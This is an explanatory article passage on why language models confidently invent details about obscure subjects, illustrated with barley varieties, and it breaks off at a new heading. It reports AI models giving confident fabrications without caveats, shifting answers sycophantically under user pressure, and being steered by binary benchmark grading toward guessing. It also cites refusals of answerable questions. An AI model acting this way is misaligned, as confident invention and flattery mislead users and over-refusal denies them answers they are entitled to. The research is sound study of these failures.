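Semantic entropy can also raise a false alarm. OATML asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. All were correct, but "1998" doesn't entail "1 October 1998", so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation.

Crop varieties offer many chances for this mistake because a barley variety can have more than one correct release year or breeder, and a rose can have more than one correct name.

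A looser rule for grouping answers can put conflicting answers together. For the biographies, OATML grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, "1987" matches both "12 March 1987" and "5 June 1987", although the two full dates conflict. If the software compares each new answer only with the first in a group, and the first is "1987", all three can end up together. The language model that judges meaning can also match answers that differ in meaning. OATML found a case where it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames.

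More precise questions avoid much of this trouble. SimpleQA required questions to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". For a barley, "In what year did this variety join the UK National List?" is better than "When was it released?", and separate questions about the breeder and parents are better than a request for a full profile.

### Reading five answers about a variety

The more often a model repeats the same false answer, the less five matching answers can be trusted. Suppose someone asks a model five times who bred each of 1,000 obscure barleys. The numbers below are invented, and every guess is counted as wrong for simplicity.

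| What the model has learned | Barleys | Chance that all five answers match | Barleys with five matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right breeder, with a probability of 0.97 | 200 | 86% | 172 |
| A wrong breeder, with a probability of 0.97 | 100 | 86% | 86 |
| Nothing, so it guesses among four breeders as for Aldmoor | 700 | 1.3% | 9 |

All five answers name the same breeder for about 267 barleys, and that breeder is correct for 172 of them, or 64 per cent. This is much higher than the 20 per cent of breeders the model has learned correctly, but more than a third of the unanimous answers are false. Asking twenty times instead of five would raise the figure only to about 67 per cent, because the extra answers would remove guesses that matched by chance but not errors the model repeats every time. When four answers match and one differs, the majority is right only about 22 per cent of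 the time in this example, since most such splits come from guessing.

Conflicting answers are easier to interpret than matching ones. If five answers to a precise question give five different years, at least four are wrong, and the fifth probably is too. The right answer can still be among them. OATML describes a model that sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a closely related wrong one. But the disagreement doesn't show which answer is right, so a user needs a variety register or a trial report. A reply of "I don't know" among the five is also a sign of uncertainty, even if the other four agree.

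These inferences require a fresh conversation for each question and an assistant that isn't searching the web. With search on, all five answers may agree because they come from the same page.

Five matching answers can also reflect a default answer that the model gives for any unfamiliar barley. A user can check for this by asking the same question about an invented variety, such as "Aldmoor". If the model names the same breeder again, the matching answers about the real variety are very weak evidence that the breeder is correct.

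## How does a model come to treat a subject it barely knows as familiar?

An assistant with no information about Aldmoor could say so, but only if its internal activity differs between names it has learned about and names it hasn't. Researchers have found such differences in several models. They have also found cases where a model recognises a name and then answers as though it also had the particular fact requested.

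### How a model recalls a fact

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. The rest of the layer works on each token separately.

Suppose the prompt is "The barley Maris Otter was bred by". No single token identifies the variety, since several varieties begin with "Maris" and "Otter" alone could mean the animal. In the early layers, attention heads combine information from the name's tokens at its last token, forming a representation of the whole subject. In later layers, other heads extract the attribute needed to complete the prompt, here the breeder, and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model computes the next token.

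Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this sequence in two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (about 2 and 9 billion parameters). They ran a model on a prompt about a subject it didn't know, replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a prompt about a subject it did know, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the known subject's answer. They repeated this for different layers and attention heads to find which ones carried the information that changed the prediction. Heads that extract attributes also attended more to the name when the model knew the subject.

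*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes neurons in the open model Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one particular subject, at the last token of its name, across differently worded prompts. The clearest examples are for popular subjects. Many names have no such neuron, and an obscure barley variety probably has no neuron this distinct.

### Features for known and unknown names

Most neurons help represent many unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large set of such patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers call a pattern a feature when they can link it to a concept, usually by reading the passages of text that activate it.

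If x is the model's representation of a token, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where d<sub>j</sub> is the pattern for feature j, a<sub>j</sub> is how active that feature is (usually zero), and b is a constant. Researchers can "steer" the model by adding a multiple of d<sub>j</sub> to x and watching how the output changes.

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the Gemma base models for attributes such as a film's director. They labelled a subject "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they searched for features that, for all four kinds of subject, were active on one group and almost never on the other. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers. One feature is active on unknown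 names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" but not on "Michael Jordan" or "Yellow Submarine".

The labels are imperfect because a model can guess correctly. If the same rule were applied to barley varieties, a model that correctly guessed "spring" and "malting" would be labeled as knowing a variety it had never encountered.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown subjects to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of them. Turning up the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them, and turning up the known-name feature made it decline slightly fewer than it did without steering. Removing the unknown-name pattern from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. In one case, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't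 exist. When the researchers turned up the known-name feature, it invented an answer. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders learned their features from base models, yet those features also affected whether the chat models refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training reuses a distinction the base model had already learned. That is plausible, since telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones helps predict text. But a model that makes this distinction can still report its knowledge inaccurately. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown subject, its answer leaned towards "Yes".

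### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate version of the model from 30 million features and used it to trace how features influence one another on a given prompt. They then tested the traced steps by changing the features in the original model.

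One prompt concerned Michael Batkin, a name Haiku didn't recognise. When Haiku continued plain text like a base model, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked the same thing as an assistant, it apologised and replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

In the assistant's case, features for sport pushed towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. The conversation format activates these "can't answer" features whatever the question, so declining appears to be Haiku's default. Features for unfamiliar names also push towards an apology.

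Michael Jordan's name, by contrast, activates features specific to Jordan. These activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Haiku then answers "Basketball".

The arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the answer isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active again, though more weakly. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Haiku answered that it couldn't confidently name one, and none of those features were active.

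The researchers changed the features in all four prompts.

| Question about | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | "Known answer" turned up | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Josh Batson | "Known answer" turned up | Haiku makes up an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" turned down | Haiku eventually declines |
| Michael Jordan | "Known answer" turned down | Haiku sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
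| Michael Jordan | "Unknown name" turned up | Not enough to make Haiku decline |

The Batkin result resembles what happens with Aldmoor. Once nothing stops the model from answering, it has only the category to base an answer on, so it picks a sport much as it might pick a release year.

The last row doesn't fit the explanation well, because turning up the "unknown name" features should have strengthened the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also report that they generally had to push features far beyond their original levels to get an interesting effect, and conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The Karpathy case shows that a recognised name can set off an invented answer in one model, but not how often this happens.

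### When familiar associations take over

A model may also retrieve something real about the subject and build a false answer from it. Haiku's answer about Karpathy, for example, was a reasonable guess for a deep-learning researcher. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) calls these errors "associated hallucinations" and distinguishes them from errors with no strong link to the subject. The Llama model tested produced associated hallucinations through much the same internal process as correct recall. Methods that use a model's internal activity to detect errors therefore did badly on them, with an AUROC of roughly 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

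A model can also confuse a rare subject with a similar, more famous one. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) gives the example of a prompt describing Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur. The words about founding technology companies activated associations with Elon Musk, which grew stronger from layer to layer until "Musk" was far more probable than "Ganor". In the same way, a model might give a little-known potato whose name begins with "Maris" the history of Maris Piper.

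### Do models rely on these features?

Steering can produce behaviour that a model's ordinary activity would not. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested for this by re-examining the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had steered in Gemma 2 2B. Instead of pushing a feature to an extreme, they copied its natural value from a question about an unknown subject into a matched question about a known one. They then calculated

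$$\text{share reproduced} = \frac{\text{change in abstention after copying the value}}{\text{natural difference in abstention}}.$$

Suppose a model declines 70 per cent of questions about unknown barleys and 10 per cent of questions about known ones. If copying the feature's value raises the 10 per cent to 13, the feature reproduces 3 of the 60 points, or 5 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

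Che and Li confirmed that the features separate known from unknown subjects. They also confirmed that strong steering with the unknown-name feature makes the model decline, but this worked only when they pushed the feature beyond its natural range. Copying natural values reproduced only a small fraction of the difference in abstention. The test can detect real effects, since it found one for a separate instruction-refusal feature.

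The model answered less accurately when a prompt used a rare alias for a subject than when it used the common name. Setting the known-name feature for the alias to the value it had for the common name didn't restore the lost accuracy.

This is a serious problem for the idea that one feature is the switch, though the model might still recognise names in a way that affects its answers. The information could be spread over many features, so that changing one makes little difference. Che and Li also tested a broader pattern, the average difference between a model's activity on known and unknown subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this pattern into questions about known subjects reproduced much of the abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown subjects had little effect. In Gemma the results were the other way round. They didn't test Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues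 had changed groups of features, but Lindsey's team also needed strong interventions, so the same doubt applies.

### Uncertainty that doesn't stop the answer

A model's internal activity can indicate that a question has no answer without leading the model to decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, just before each one produced the first token of its reply. They compared the raw score (logit) of the strongest token that could begin an answer with that of the strongest token that could begin a phrase such as "I don't know":

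$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6 per cent of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the models went on to do.

Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But Δ was above zero for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent in the best model to 41 per cent in the worst.

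Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that raise or lower Δ. The parts that favour answering tend to come earlier. For the first 80 per cent of the layers, the total moves towards answering, even on questions that the model eventually declines. The parts that favour declining act mostly in the last layers and are often too weak to reverse the total. On one unanswerable question, for example, Qwen 3.5 4B still had a Δ of +3.25 after the late push towards declining, so it answered.

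Multiplying by ten the output of the parts that favour answering nearly eliminated refusals of answerable questions. But the model still answered many unanswerable questions, even after multiplying by a thousand the output of the parts that favour declining.

A lower Δ shows that a model leans less towards answering, but not that it recognises that a question has no answer. The models also leaned towards declining about 32 per cent of the questions they could have answered, so the problem isn't simply a lack of caution. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions to Δ, and its decisions about when to answer were 12 percentage points more accurate than the models' own, which is better evidence that the models had information they didn't use.

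The unanswerable questions had no definitive answer or came without the text needed to answer them. They are therefore closer to a question about Aldmoor than to one about a real barley, which has a breeder even if the model may not have learned who it was. Nguyen and colleagues say their study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't recall

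Sometimes a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately, and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly every fact in their benchmark. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the next detail. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions about the fact, two of them in reverse. For a barley, a direct question would be "Who bred this variety?" and a reverse one would be "Which variety did this breeder produce?"

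The best models failed to directly recall 26 to 34 per cent of the facts, and rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with rarity measured by Wikipedia page views.

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | About 96% | About 83% |

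Out of 100 facts from the least-viewed pages, the model had failed to store about 5 and had stored about 35 others that it couldn't reliably recall without reasoning.

Part of that gap comes from how storage and recall were defined. A model passed the storage test if it succeeded at either of two tasks, but it passed the recall test only if most of its answers to all four questions were right. Reverse questions were often harder than direct ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts on direct questions and 74 per cent on reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder, so the models could recognise many answers they failed to produce.

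Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found traces of correct answers that smaller models did not give. They gave eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, questions from the long-tail test by Mallen and colleagues, and examined cases where the model's top choice for the first token was wrong. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, picked the right token over other answers of the same type in 27 to 31 per cent of these cases. An identical probe trained on shuffled labels did so in 10 to 15 per cent, so chance explains only part of the result.

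The format of a prompt can determine whether a model gives such an answer. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model where a model answered a question correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. Copying internal activity from the successful version into the failed one restored the right first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with at most 12 per cent when the activity came from a different question. When the researchers directly strengthened the right first token in failed answers, the model produced that token in at least 83 per cent of cases, but the complete answer was right in only 31 to 38 per cent.

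### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Working step by step can help a model recall a fact even when the question has no steps, as with "Who bred this barley?" Calderon and colleagues found that in models built for reasoning, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that hadn't passed the storage test.

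In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps models recall facts, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Extra computation explains some of the benefit. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent with reasoning off to 26.2 per cent with the filler. More filler helped only up to a point, and it never matched real reasoning.

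Recalling related facts explains most of the remaining benefit of reasoning. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the same model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit. For example, recalling the names of a barley's sister varieties might help a model recall who bred it.

The same process can make an invention worse. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the claims in the reasoning and found that reasoning containing a false claim was substantially more likely to end in a false answer.

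### What this suggests about an obscure barley

None of these experiments used crop varieties, so applying them to barley is an inference. Suppose a real Scottish malting barley appears in a dozen variety lists, but only one trial report gives its parents. The model has seen the name often enough to recognise it as a barley, and it has read a great deal about Scotland, malting and barley breeding. If recognising the name suppresses the model's tendency to decline to answer, as it seemed to in the Karpathy case, the model will answer. It will choose parents it associates with Scottish malting barleys, so they will look plausible, as the ImageNet paper did.

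DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday may have the same explanation, since his name appears on many research papers, which hardly ever give a birthday. Groot's answers about *Tradescantia* also fit, because the plant is very familiar but the place where a botanist first published its name is obscure.

Familiarity with the crop and region may not be enough to make a model answer. The Batkin question was about sport, which Haiku had plenty of information about, but Haiku still declined because it didn't recognise the name. By that reasoning, an assistant should be more likely to decline a question about Aldmoor than one about a real variety with a familiar name and almost no recorded history.

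A model's response is harder to predict when a variety's name is an ordinary word, such as Concerto. If the model relies on whether the word itself is familiar, it would be especially likely to invent a history for an obscure barley with such a name. If it combines the name with the word "barley" before recognising anything, it might still decline to answer. Researchers could test this by asking about invented barleys, half named after common words and half given made-up names like Aldmoor, and comparing how often the model declines in each group.

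## Why does an assistant guess, and sound certain, when it could say it does not know?

Pretraining leads a base model to guess a barley's release year instead of writing "I don't know". Post-training partly corrects this. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still guess too often because the most popular tests of language models reward guessing.

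### What a guess is worth

Most of these tests use binary grading, in which a correct answer scores 1 and any other reply, including "I don't know", scores 0. Suppose an assistant's best guess at an obscure barley's release year is 1987, with a 0.15 chance of being right. Answering "1987" scores 0.15 points on average, while declining scores nothing. Even a guess at both parents, with one chance in 4,950 of being right, scores slightly more on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues give a proof, which they call trivial, that declining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

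A penalty for wrong answers changes the choice. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering exactly when it is confident enough.

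| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold (t) | Obscure barley's year (p = 0.15) | Famous barley's year (p = 0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (binary grading) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 1 point | 0.5 | −0.70 | 0.94 |
| 3 points | 0.75 | −2.40 | 0.88 |
| 9 points | 0.9 | −7.50 | 0.70 |

(The first version of the paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Guessing can raise the score on a whole test considerably. Suppose two assistants face 1,000 questions about release years, and each has learned 200 of the answers. One declines the other 800 questions and scores 20 per cent. The other guesses at all of them, gets about 120 more right and scores 32 per cent, but also gives 680 false answers. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put the second assistant well ahead. If each correct answer earned a point and each mistake lost one, the first would have 200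 points and the second −360.

Some exams for people discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers or giving partial credit for blanks. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE and NEET exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates usually know the rule in advance, so they can work out when a guess is worth the risk.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, covering subjects such as graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Under its scoring guide, an honest "I don't know" may still get a lower mark than a "fair" answer containing a hallucination.

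Several of the other benchmarks also use a language model to compare each answer with the correct one. That model can mistakenly accept a confident wrong answer, which slightly increases the advantage of guessing.

Researchers have built tests that measure hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more of them will solve the problem. They contrast hallucination with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which one dedicated test could discourage because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. Declining to answer loses points on every test that counts only correct answers. A developer who improves a model's score on one hallucination test by making it decline more often may therefore lower its scores on nine better-known benchmarks.

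The same incentive applies to an assistant with web search. If a search for the breeder of a barley variety finds nothing, binary grading still favours guessing a name.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Benchmark scores are a step removed from training. The best-known evidence of how post-training changes models is still GPT-4, whose calibration on multiple-choice questions became much worse after reinforcement learning.

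A loss of knowledge can't easily explain the change. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also compares both versions on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the post-trained model 74.0 per cent. Some scores rose and others fell, for example from 51.7 to 63.3 per cent on a chemistry exam and from 91.4 to 86.2 per cent on SAT mathematics.

An earlier experiment points to a simpler cause. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. This tends to concentrate probability on the answers that earn the most reward. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an assistant trained this way looked very badly calibrated, but that recalculating its probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests.

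In the barley example, suppose a base model gives four possible breeders probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and post-training multiplies the logits by 2.5. The leading breeder's probability rises to 0.59 and the last one's falls to 0.02, though the model has learned nothing new about the barley. Two separately sampled answers now agree 44 per cent of the time instead of 30. Sampling at a temperature of 2.5 would restore the original probabilities exactly. Real post-training changes much more than one multiplier, and the 2022 researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature change couldn't repair.

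Later tests on small open models gave broadly similar results. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) examined models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. These models were poorly calibrated, but adjusting the temperature and further fine-tuning for calibration each helped. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that a Mistral model's calibration suffered after the same kind of preference training.

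Post-training can also make a model's answers depend more on the wording of the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 on reworded versions of the same questions. Rewording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. The base model was well calibrated on each wording, so combining its answers to several wordings gave little improvement.

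Reasoning before answering can also make a model miscalibrated, even without post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models that were well calibrated when they answered immediately.

Good calibration alone wouldn't make an assistant decline to answer. A model could assign 1987 an accurate probability of 0.15 and still give that year as its answer. Calibration gives the model the information it needs to decide when to decline, but training also has to teach it to use that information.

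### Learning to answer from unfamiliar examples

Post-training usually includes fine-tuning on example answers, which can teach a model to invent details. Suppose a developer hires someone to write an answer about an obscure barley, and the writer looks up its breeder and parents in a register and gives them correctly. If those facts were missing from the model's pretraining data, the example pairs an unfamiliar name with a confident list of details. The model may learn to produce such lists long before it learns those facts.

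In 2024, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on questions and answers, varying the share of facts the model didn't already know. The more unknown facts the data contained, the more the model hallucinated. According to Kalai and colleagues, the hallucination rate could fall at first and rise only later in training. Also in 2024, Kang and colleagues found that models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given in unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. For instance, if every such example names a breeder, the model learns to name one.

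In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) repeated the experiment on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They prepared seven training sets of equal size for each model, with the share of unknown facts ranging from 0% to 100%. They trained the model on each set for 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 passes, and in a further run stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest. Accuracy on the test questions fell in all three models as the share of unknown facts rose, and longer training made the fall steeper.

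Training on unfamiliar facts seems to have disrupted the models' recall of facts they had already stored, rather than erasing those facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues looked for features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. They then adjusted single features in the models trained only on unknown facts, which recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy. A model fine-tuned on known facts could also recall 72 to 87 per cent of the recovered facts.

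But this experiment doesn't show that the models became more willing to guess. None of them had been trained to decline, so they answered every question, and the researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. The rise in hallucinations is therefore the same as the fall in accuracy. The longer runs also differ from ordinary post-training, in which developers generally make only a few passes over the data. Kang and colleagues' finding about imitation bears more directly on why an assistant names a breeder when it could decline.

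### Reasoning training and refusals

Many recent assistants have had further training to work through problems before answering. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models are better at declining to answer. They put questions from 20 datasets to 20 of the leading models of the time. Some questions had unknown answers, false premises or missing details, and others depended on outdated information or personal opinion.

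Reasoning training made the models worse at declining to answer, by 24 per cent on average. They got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects developers had trained them to reason about. Larger models were little better at declining than smaller ones.

This fits Kalai and colleagues' account. Reasoning training usually rewards a correct final answer to a problem that has one, so a model is rarely trained on questions it should decline to answer. But the result doesn't prove that the reward caused the change, because reasoning training alters many things at once.

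*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal activity indicates whether a problem is solvable, but that their answers often don't acknowledge when it isn't. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between models' internal signals and their answers.

Sometimes a reasoning model neither answers nor declines. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) reports a test of requests for computer code in which MiniMax-M3 spent its entire output limit reasoning on 28 of 361 prompts. Five of the 28 still had no answer after the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens.

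These findings are compatible with the evidence that reasoning helps models recall rare facts. The same training can help a model recall the name of a barley's breeder if it has stored it, and also make the model less likely to answer that it doesn't know if it hasn't.

### Does benchmark scoring really drive training?

Kalai and colleagues support their account with a mathematical argument and a review of benchmarks, not with records of how any company trained its models. Developers generally try to keep benchmark questions out of training, because a model that has seen the answers gets a meaningless score. So it isn't obvious how a benchmark's grading rule could affect what the model learns.

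One reason an assistant guesses is that developers train many versions of a model and, if they compare them by accuracy, will tend to keep the versions that guess.

The other route is a training reward that uses the benchmark's scoring rule. Suppose a developer samples eight replies to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Under binary grading, if all eight score zero, nothing changes, whether they are false years or refusals. If one guess is right, it becomes more likely, and the other replies, including any refusals, become less likely. Eight guesses that each have a 0.15 chance of being right will include at least one correct answer 73 per cent of the time. Over thousands of questions, training therefore reinforces some guesses but never a refusal. If mistakes were penalised, wrong guesses would score below refusals, and training would make them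 less likely.

Another objection is that the argument predicts more guessing than assistants actually do. If declining never scores better than guessing under binary grading, a model trained only for benchmark scores should never decline, yet assistants often do, as Haiku did with Batkin. Kalai and colleagues also cite work showing that post-training reduces some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They respond that binary grading makes further progress an "uphill battle", not that it cancels everything else developers do. This claim is more believable but harder to test, since almost any rate of guessing is compatible with it.

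Other explanations don't involve benchmarks. Even in theory, pretraining produces guesses when the training text leaves facts out. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can reinforce guessing even when no score rewards it. Human raters may also prefer a specific answer to an admission of ignorance, so a company that stopped using binary benchmarks could still reward guessing through its raters.

Binary grading is very probably one of several causes. The argument about incentives is sound, and it would predict the decline in abstention after reasoning training. But none of this evidence shows how much of an assistant's guessing comes from scoring. A better test is to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, or to state a confidence threshold in the prompt and see whether the model follows it.

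### Why a guess sounds certain

An assistant could guess and say that it is guessing. It often doesn't, partly because of the text it learned from. Seed catalogues, registers and encyclopaedias state facts without hedging, as in "Released in 1987 by the Hexley Plant Station" (a fictional breeder from the Aldmoor table). A model that has learned to write in this style will use it for any barley, including varieties it knows little about.

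When a model writes "Aldmoor was released in 1987", it might give "was", "released" and "in" probabilities above 0.9 each, but "1987" a probability of only 0.15. The software displays every word in the same way, so the reader can't see that the year was much less certain than the rest.

To express doubt, a model has to produce words such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure". How likely it is to produce them depends on how people use them in similar text. When a catalogue says that a variety was "probably released around 1950", the compiler was unsure of the date. But if a barley appears only once in the training text, with a definite date, the model will have trouble learning that date and will have seen no hedge attached to it. Training therefore has to teach the model separately to hedge when the model itself is uncertain.

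Deciding how a model should hedge is also hard. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model reporting its exact confidence would produce odd sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." A less precise answer is often better. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct for Kalai's birthday, and "probably the late twentieth century" might be right for a barley whose exact year the model hasn't learned. But neither answer would get credit on a test that asks for a date and grades the reply as right or wrong.

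Human feedback can make an assistant sound more confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), an overview of research, describes how annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. An annotator who can't check a barley's parentage may well prefer the answer that names two parents. If so, the assistant learns to name parents whether or not they are right.

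### When stated confidence and probability disagree

Asking an assistant how sure it is doesn't necessarily reveal its internal probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that post-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by a user. An assistant that has just written "1987" may therefore be more confident in that year than if a user had suggested it.

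Pressure from the user can have the opposite effect. Assistants are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user, and the same paper describes models adjusting their confidence to match a user's beliefs. If a user insists that Aldmoor was released in 1992, the assistant may switch from 1987 to 1992 and sound just as sure. In both cases, the assistant's confidence depends on who gave the answer, which has no bearing on whether it is true.

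Dasu and colleagues measured how often models warn users about an invention. They gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that no honest answer could satisfy. Many of the requests were about software packages that, much like Aldmoor, have plausible names but don't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses. On a sample of 138, it agreed with human labels 130 times about whether a model had hallucinated, refused or given a sound answer.

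Among the responses that contained an invention, 66 per cent presented it confidently and without a caveat. In fewer than 34 per cent, a model warned that something might not exist and then wrote the code anyway. The rest either solved a different task without saying so or contained only placeholders or repeated text.

Stronger models hedged more often, which is better for the user, but a warning followed by invented code is still a poor substitute for declining to answer. The equivalent for a barley would be "I can't confirm this variety, but it was bred in Fife in 2004." The user may forget the warning and remember only the invented place and date.

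The confident inventions could be very detailed. When a user asked about a nonexistent package for loading settings from a file, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which hallucinated least of the 17 models, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. Familiar names, such as Microsoft or the real parents in Aldmoor's profile, can make a user less inclined to check the rest.

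The wording of a request also mattered. Models invented things 21 percentage points more often when the prompt presented the task as routine work than when the prompt was a question. A request to "write the catalogue entry for Aldmoor" may therefore be riskier than "Is there a barley called Aldmoor?", because it implies the variety exists and calls for the confident style of a catalogue.

Dasu and colleagues also gave the models 91 similar requests that could be satisfied, and they wrongly refused in only one of 1,547 responses. The models in this test could probably have declined many more impossible requests before they began turning down reasonable ones. This may not hold for factual questions, since the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied leaned towards declining about a third of the questions they could have answered.

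### How fluent writing affects trust

Experiments suggest that readers don't ignore a confident tone. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more likely people were to trust it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style weakened people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar also points out that a chatbot's reply seems tailored because it is specific to the user's question. An invented profile of Aldmoor would seem tailored too, because it would give the breeder, year and parents that the user asked for.

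In a 2026 study by communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. If people who rate answers for AI developers react the same way, an assistant could earn as much reward for a polished paragraph that names the wrong breeder as for the right name alone.

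## How often do models invent details about rare or non-existent subjects?

On one benchmark in late 2026, the hallucination rate was 59 per cent for a leading OpenAI model and 4 per cent for a leading Google one. Rates on other tests range from below 1 per cent to above 80. They vary partly because some models guess more readily than others, and partly because testers divide the number of false answers by different totals.

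### One set of answers, three rates

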